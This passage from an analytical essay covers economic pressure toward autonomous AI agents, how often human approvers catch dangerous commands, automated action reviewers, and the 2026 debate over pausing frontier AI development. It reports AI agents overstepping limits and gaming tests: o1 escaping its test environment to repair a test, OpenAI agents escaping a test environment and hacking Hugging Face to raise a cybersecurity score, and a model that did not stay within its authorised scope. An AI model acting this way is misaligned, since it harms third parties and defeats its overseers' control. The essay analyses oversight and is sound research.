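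He then turns to speed and applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a whole system runs when one part of it speeds up. If human checks take up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, better software can at most double its speed. A rival that trades without human checks has no such limit. As software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing the person becomes more worthwhile, even if the replacement is worse at some things.

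The person may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, were increasingly deciding games.

Anthropic has since run into the same limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck as the company's Claude models wrote more of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

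Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he adds that "the pressure will always be there". Some people who rely on him leave out the concession. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites him under the heading "Agency seems inevitable". *LLMs as a planning overhang*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that, since people will make agents anyway, it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down research on tools that make plans, so that agents arrive before there are powerful planning tools for them to use. The only reason it gives for thinking that people will make agents anyway is that machine-learning researchers love making things, which is a weak basis for speeding up something dangerous.

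### What each human check costs

Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to move a company's bookings to a new system. It takes 15 seconds per step, or 50 minutes in all, and a person takes 30 seconds to approve a step. Two of the steps, emailing the customers and deleting the old records, are irreversible. That proportion is close to the roughly 0.8 per cent of actions that seemed to be irreversible in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of nearly a million actions by agents.

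| When a person approves | Approvals | Human time | Total time | Total time with software ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 200 | 100 min | 150 min | 105 min |
| At every tenth step | 20 | 10 min | 60 min | 15 min |
| Only at irreversible steps | 2 | 1 min | 51 min | 6 min |

Checking every tenth step saves 90 minutes over checking them all, and checking only the irreversible steps saves 99. The last column shows why Gwern expects the pressure to grow. Making the software ten times faster shortens the job by less than a third for a customer who approves every step, but by almost nine-tenths for one who approves only two. The first customer also has to sit at the screen for the whole job.

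Approval at every step lets the person stop any action before it happens. With approval at every tenth step, the person can notice that the work is going wrong and undo most of it, but each irreversible step has a nine-in-ten chance of falling between checks, so the agent would probably email the customers without asking. Approval at only the two irreversible steps takes the least time and lets the person stop either one. But someone has to identify those steps in advance, and the person doesn't see the other 198. If the agent misread the dates at step 12, every new booking might be wrong by the time it asked to delete the old ones, and the person couldn't tell from that request alone.

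The comparison also depends on people reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In the 200-step job, three-quarters of the approvals would come after the fiftieth. At those rates, a person asked to approve every step would catch a dangerous command placed at random at most about 8 per cent of the time.

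The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of such requests, most of which are presumably harmless, and reject 39 per cent of its plans. People can reject a plan for reasons other than danger, but the figure suggests that they think harder about a plan than about the hundredth command. If the plan took no longer to read than a command, approving it and the two irreversible steps would take a minute and a half. Those three approvals might give the person more control than 200 would.

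### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern argues, second, that agents will give better advice than tools, as well as getting more done. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, which examples to study and how long to think. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and became better than any human only after it played against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

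This argument is convincing about training but has little bearing on what people must let a system do afterwards. A system can play Go against itself or choose which picture to study next inside a developer's computers, without access to anybody's bank account. A company can train a system by letting it act and then sell it as an adviser. For example, professional Go players now analyse their games with programs that learned in much the same way as AlphaGo.

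*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a more worrying version of the argument. It agrees that companies build agents because customers want them, but adds that developers can't reliably produce a docile tool even if they try, because training a model to solve harder problems also tends to make it more persistent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. If this is right, a company trying to build a tool could end up with something that behaves like an agent. But o1 could get out only because the testers had let it run commands. A model that can only show text to a reader has to persuade the reader to act on it.

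### Proposals for something less than a full agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the main economic argument that AI tools need not become autonomous agents in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each of which does a limited task and then stops. One service might translate a contract, another might check it against the law, and a person would decide whether to sign. Together such services could do almost any job, including AI research, without any of them pursuing long-term goals of its own. In Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but predicts that narrow tools will "win out economically".

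The obvious reply is that someone has to pass the work from one service to the next, and customers will pay for software that does this. A chain of services run by such software is an agent. The products companies have sold since 2019 partly fit both views. Most are general models that do many jobs, which is not what Drexler had in mind, but people largely use the agents built on them for small, limited tasks. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before finishing or stopping for another reason.

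The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want developers to concentrate on AI that doesn't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain data and answer questions, stating how uncertain it was. It would have no goals of its own. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, and developers could use it as a guardrail on agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would do harm, and the system would block the action if that probability was too high.

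Bengio accepts the objection that competitors will build agents whatever cautious developers do, and offers the guardrail as a way to make those agents safer. But the guardrail protects people only from agents whose developers install it, and the most careless developers are the least likely to do so. People would also be tempted to turn a Scientist AI that gave excellent answers into an agent, using the kind of short program described above, so its owners would have to control who could use it and how.

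Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers may build agents but should stop before the highest level of autonomy. They define the levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only the text it produces | Everything the program does |
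| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what inputs | Which functions the program uses |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | It writes new code and runs it | Nothing, if it can go beyond the limits they set |

The researchers examined values such as safety, privacy and efficiency at each level. They found that giving up more control brings some benefits but increases most of the risks, because errors build up over many steps and an agent with broad access can do more damage. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

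The top level is hard to define. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which would make them fully autonomous according to the table. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and most coding agents work within limits that their users or developers have set. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, still describes fully autonomous agents as "not yet in operation".

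Mitchell and colleagues reply to people who think full autonomy would be useful, but not to the objection that if one developer declines to build it, a rival will. The booking example suggests a partial answer. Cutting approvals from 200 to two saves 99 minutes, and removing the last two saves only one more. For jobs like this, a developer who keeps those two approvals gives up very little, so commercial pressure is weakest at the step Mitchell and colleagues oppose. That isn't true of high-frequency trading, where even one human check would be too slow.

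### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) dispute the assumption that more capable agents must be more autonomous in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. By this definition, a program that only does sums but runs all night unsupervised is far more autonomous than a highly capable agent that must ask before every action. To illustrate this, they imagine an agent that keeps the same model and software throughout and is asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI.

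| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises documents on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edit the plan and take over any task |
| Consultant | Does the research and asks for the user's views | Comment and ask for changes |
| Approver | Asks only for passwords, missing information and consent to important actions | Approve or refuse |
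| Observer | Delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

They suggest that an independent body should issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may work. The developer would have to supply evidence and renew the certificate after giving the agent new software or a new setting. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

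Feng and colleagues have shown that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, but developers make that choice while competing for customers. A company that keeps its users as collaborators may lose them to one that lets them be observers. An autonomy certificate would prevent this only if the law, or enough large customers, required it.

Their method of measuring autonomy has another problem. The tester first lets the agent attempt a task alone, then gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and bases the autonomy level on how much help it needed. An incompetent agent that needs constant help would get the same low rating as a capable one whose designers make it consult its user, even though the incompetent agent may be free to act without consulting anyone.

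### How much people delegate now

Anthropic, which sells AI agents, publishes the best public data on how they are supervised. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, in which the customer hands over the task, compared with about 50 per cent of uses of its chat service.

Anthropic's later study covered millions of interactions up to early 2026. At that time Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it take every action without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it in 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5 per cent for new users. The company concludes that people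 move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily and didn't jump when a new model came out. This suggests that people were giving more freedom to models they already had, which supports Feng and colleagues.

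A person seemed to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions taken by agents that customers built on Claude. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and it sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Human involvement was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can test the results, so supervision may develop differently in medicine or law.

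In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those it judges too risky. If it blocks three in a row, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, the company announced that most of its other apps would follow. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in a test in which people refused 13.6 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions had already been starting with all permission checks off, so many users would otherwise have had no review.

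The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their method and may have differed in other ways.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and that automated review is better than constant requests for confirmation. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He is most worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or software that could do harm, which is close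 to what Robbins calls envelopment.

The new default supports both Feng and colleagues and Gwern. The same models had more autonomy after the change because a company decided to give it to them. But the company chose more autonomy, as Gwern predicted, and partly for the reason he gave. The company says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also has a mode with automated review.

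### Why ability is not permission

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. The model succeeds at tasks of that length only about half the time.

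People rarely give agents that much freedom. By METR's measure, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could handle tasks of nearly five hours with a success rate of one-half, while even the longest turns in Claude Code were around 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time. METR's tests also involve no user interruptions or real consequences. A success rate of one-half is a poor reason to leave an agent alone with a company's accounts, though it may be good enough for a program that somebody will test before using.

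### Agents in AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means that it does large parts of a task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

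IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic produced these figures by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and having Claude models judge how much of each kind of work the AI did. Claude therefore assessed its own contribution. The rise may also look more sudden than it was, because work counts towards the 26 per cent only once Claude goes from collaborating on it to leading it.

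Outsiders can't easily check the result. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that evidence on this subject depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that tests of ability may not reflect how much work companies automate, and proposed measuring the automation and its oversight directly. Anthropic's index is a step in that direction, and the company plans to publish such figures regularly.

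It also reports that in August about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's main internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Checking each one for 30 seconds would have taken about 52,000 people a month of full-time work. Software checked the decisions instead and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. People still set and supervise the tasks, but they can't watch most of what the agents do.

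### Who decides how far delegation goes

Gwern's economic argument is mainly about the cost of checking, but a business also has to consider the cost of mistakes. Suppose a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour, so a 30-second check costs 50 cents. Suppose also that one action in 47,000 is dangerous, the rate at which Anthropic's software blocked them, and that the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of those. The check pays for itself only if the average dangerous action would do at least about $173,000 of damage. At a step where one action in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to about $370. These numbers are rough, but by the same reasoning, a company that drops most checks has good reason to keep the few at steps where dangerous actions are more common or more damaging.

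As with the hotel's robot dog, the company has that reason only if it has to pay for the damage. Liability law can therefore affect how much companies delegate, even if it never mentions autonomy.

Regulators can also limit what automated systems do without putting a person back at every step. Gwern uses Knight Capital to illustrate how hard it is for people to step in when software acts very fast. The American trading firm lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012, when faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders. But American rules at the time already required brokers that automated their trading to have automatic controls that blocked orders above limits set by people, and the regulator later fined Knight because its controls were inadequate.

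Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would profit if governments followed this advice, but the evidence about tired reviewers supports it. A law could instead specify what an agent may access, which actions need a person's consent, and who must be able to stop it. If the law applied to every company selling in a market, a careful developer wouldn't lose customers there to a careless one. Competitors abroad would still be a problem, as they are for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

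Customers have some power too. A company's administrators can turn off auto mode for all their staff, and a hospital can refuse to buy an agent that changes prescriptions by itself. Developers can also hold back when they think the risk is too high. In 2026 some agents went beyond what people had authorised them to do, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training as a result.

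The pressure to delegate is strong, so people will probably hand over many more of the 200 steps in jobs like the booking example. They may not hand over the decision to delete the old records, which a person could check in 30 seconds. Whether a person still makes that decision will depend much more on the agent's developer, the company that uses it and the law than on what the agent can do.

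## The 2026 debate over slowing AI development

In 2026, many of the people building the most advanced AI said publicly that it was moving too fast, and most of them added that their own company couldn't slow down alone. They were in effect claiming that the race was inevitable by default, since companies can keep racing even if none of them wants to. A year earlier, three entrepreneurs had made the stronger claim that AI's course was already fixed, whatever companies or governments decided.

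### The case that the path is fixed

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way. They conclude that AI able to replace human workers entirely will come whatever we choose. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

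Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions come in a fixed order and that somebody takes each step soon after it becomes possible. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart.

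Like Gwern, Barnett and colleagues expect machines that work alone to beat tools that help a worker, since a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They add that countries that refuse such machines will fall behind. They say governments could restrict nuclear power only because coal and gas do much the same job. Many countries built nuclear weapons because those weapons had no substitute.

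The nuclear example supports them less than they suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Most countries that had the bomb kept it, but dozens of others chose not to build one even though they could have.

Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor was indispensable. Bell and Gray were both free to work on the telephone and hoped to profit from it, so their case doesn't show what would have happened if a law had stopped them. A list of inventions also leaves out those that people could have made but didn't. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, gives an example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody made a serious effort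 to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Even a finished invention may be little used. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have built carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can give it up altogether. Hardly any of the AI developers who spoke up in 2026 wanted more than delay, so the fixed-path argument could be correct without counting against their position. Delay matters a great deal to someone whose job is at stake if it means a machine arrives in fifty years rather than five.

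They base their advice on inevitability and also on the claim that full automation would be good for people, since it could bring new medical cures and great material wealth. They end by inviting software engineers to join them and "help accelerate the inevitable". If more engineers can make full automation arrive sooner, engineers can also delay it by declining to join.

Luke Drago, the co-founder of another technology company, rejects this kind of determinism in *Technocalvinism* and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. Kulveit, writing on the forum LessWrong, objects that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Both replies describe what people might do, so they need support from past examples.

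### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that have advanced much more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. In the 1970s, for example, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms agreed to suspend some of their experiments. They resumed them after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California. Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace says that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

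Human reproductive cloning is the best-known case of lasting restraint. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so early attempts on people would probably have caused many miscarriages and badly damaged babies. Doctors who tried it risked losing their licences and their patients' trust. They also had little to gain, because most infertile couples had other options and a clone would take 20 years to grow up. Governments never agreed on a worldwide ban, and the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The restraint came mostly from national laws and public disgust.

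Those laws didn't stop everyone who wanted to experiment on human reproduction. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. No race followed, although a country that believed in the technology could have seen his announcement as a reason to start one.

Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. This reply is reasonable, but it limits their thesis to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages, so cloning can't test it.

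Strong encryption is a better test of restraint, which failed in that case. In the early 1990s the American government classed encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. The rules covered software but not books, so supporters of the program PGP printed its source code as a book, posted copies abroad, and had volunteers scan the pages back into a computer. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls with a spare key held for the authorities, but hardly anyone bought it. American companies complained that foreign rivals were selling encryption they weren't allowed to export. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export rules.

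| | Human cloning | Encryption in the 1990s | Training the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of going ahead | Small, and decades away | Immediate for banks and online shops | Possibly very large, within months |
| What a violator needs | A clinic, donated eggs and a surrogate mother | A computer and published mathematics | Many thousands of specialised chips and a large data centre |
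| Who is harmed if it goes wrong | The child and the mother | Mainly police and spies who lose access | Possibly people everywhere |
| Who opposed restraint | A few doctors and sects | Most of the industry | Investors, some companies and the American president |

AI resembles encryption in how much people stand to gain, and a model released for anyone to download spreads just as easily. But only a few companies make the chips needed to train a new model, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, so governments have something to inspect, which they didn't with encryption. This advantage may not last, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Slowing the leading developers for a few years is therefore more realistic than permanently preventing everyone from getting a given ability.

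### The race as a game

Whether competitors can hold back depends partly on what each gains by racing. Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or hold back, and the numbers below measure how good each outcome is for them.

| | Both hold back | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing carries no risk | 3 each | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Racing costs the racer 1.5 in accident risk | 3 each | 2.5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0.5 each |

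In the first game, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. A company that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the AI companies' position in those terms.

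In the second game, each company does best by copying the other. If its rival holds back, a company earns 3 by holding back and 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, it earns 0.5 by racing and nothing by holding back. Mutual restraint is now stable if the companies trust each other, but a race is also stable if they don't.

The payoffs also determine how much trust the companies need. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 0.5 + 2*q*, so holding back is better when *q* is more than one-half. An inspector who raised each company's confidence from 40 to 90 per cent would end the race without changing any payoff, so whether racing is inevitable in a game like this depends on verification.

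Verification alone would achieve nothing in the first game, because each company would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Racing would also have to carry a penalty, such as a fine or the risk of an accident. If the penalty lowers a racer's payoff by less than 1, racing is still the better choice. If it lowers the payoff by more than 2, holding back is better even when the rival races. Between 1 and 2, the confidence a company needs that its rival will hold back is 2 minus the penalty, so with a penalty of 1.1 it must be 90 per cent sure.

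The example assumes that accidents hurt only the company that races, which is roughly true when the harm is embarrassment over a firm's own systems. An AI that nobody could control might hurt everyone. If one company's racing imposes the loss of 1.5 on both, a company that holds back against a racer gets −1.5 instead of 0. To justify holding back, it then needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. A shared danger gives companies a better reason to make an agreement, but makes it harder to hold back without one.

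Grace works through a similar game. A player who builds powerful AI loses 1, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. If only one player builds and there is no disaster, the builder takes 10 from the other. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, a player does best by doing whatever the other does. On her numbers, no one would hold back unless the chance of disaster exceeded 45 per cent, and she reports that the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. But in her game, extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If everyone lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 8 per cent. She says that the numbers are made up and that she wants to show it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

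Real races have more than two competitors, which makes trust harder. If a company has five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five hold back is only 59 per cent.

States have faced the same problem with weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The treaty worked for most of three decades before it collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. A large AI training run is easier to find than a germ laboratory but harder to recognise than a missile, because the same data centre can also be used to answer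 customers' questions.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

Anthropic proposed the missile treaty as a loose model in June 2026, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said that AI systems might soon build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. It favoured a pause only if well-resourced companies "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reports. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. A company that makes such a conditional promise doesn't have to give anything up until everyone else has made it too, but in a race like the second game, a company that sincerely wanted to stop would make the same promise.

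On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder points out that they didn't ask for a pause.

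The signatories were describing inevitability by default. They concluded that if companies race because they can't coordinate, someone should make coordination possible, which is the opposite of what Barnett and colleagues concluded. State lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws went further in September, writing in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

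On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared such a group could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thought calls in 2023 for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

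Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Agreements between companies are more difficult because competition law may prohibit rivals from agreeing to produce less, and Amodei said some would need government support.

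Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public protects people from its misuse but does not address Amodei's main worry, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

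### What the pauses show

Companies held something back several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI announced the August pause itself, and Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report about GPT-6.1 Astra.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | Its ability to find and exploit security flaws |
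| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Security after the Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | Protecting the model from theft and improving its alignment |

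OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In its latest delay, Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, back by at least six weeks. The company says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready, while smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

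These pauses disprove the claim that competition never lets a company stop, since both companies stopped and remained among the leaders. The pauses don't show that either company would stop for a year, or while a rival was overtaking it. Some of the pauses were also in the company's own interest. A developer whose model might attack other companies or be stolen has reason to fix the problem even if it cares nothing for the public. In terms of the game, the events of the summer probably raised the companies' estimates of how much racing could harm them.

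Outsiders can't easily confirm the delays either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. The blogger accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day for other reasons, so it is hard to tell what investors thought of the announcement.

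The embedded evaluators were supposed to solve this problem. Anthropic has begun working with them, but the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving them the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who sees only some of a company's work can confirm that a particular training run hasn't started, but can't rule out that the company is doing similar work elsewhere. OpenAI made a related complaint on 30 November, saying that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

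In a second essay published the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, including what he calls speed limits on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. As a first step, Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety research.

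If a company normally produces a new generation of models every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that interval by at most 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The 14-day wait would therefore be useful mainly as a trial of the rule. The longer wait could slow progress noticeably, but only if someone could tell capability research from safety research, and the two often use the same experiments.

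OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, under which companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass successive thresholds of ability. It suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to choosing between eight equally likely words. A numerical threshold would be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. But a model does better on text it was trained on, so an inspector would have to keep the test secret. A model that predicts text well also isn't necessarily the one most likely to attack a network.

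### Washington and Beijing

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, the first game is the right model, and a country that holds back gets nothing. But if racing is dangerous enough, a country could win and still be worse off than if both countries had held back.

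China's response was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance and shut China out. The accusation has some basis. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants to deny it advanced chips and preserve the American lead. Someone who believes that China would break an agreement has reason to want both. But a rival that hears both proposals may conclude that the request to slow down is meant to keep it behind, which would undermine the trust that a joint slowdown depends on.

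The United States and China nevertheless took small steps. After a summit in September, they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either country check what the other is training. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, but auditors might still give companies some of the information they lack about one another, and governments could later make the same arrangements compulsory.

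In his second essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can make it safe. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If China stopped too, only the first reason would disappear. A leader who says a pause is impossible may mean that nobody could enforce one, or that he wouldn't want one even if somebody could.

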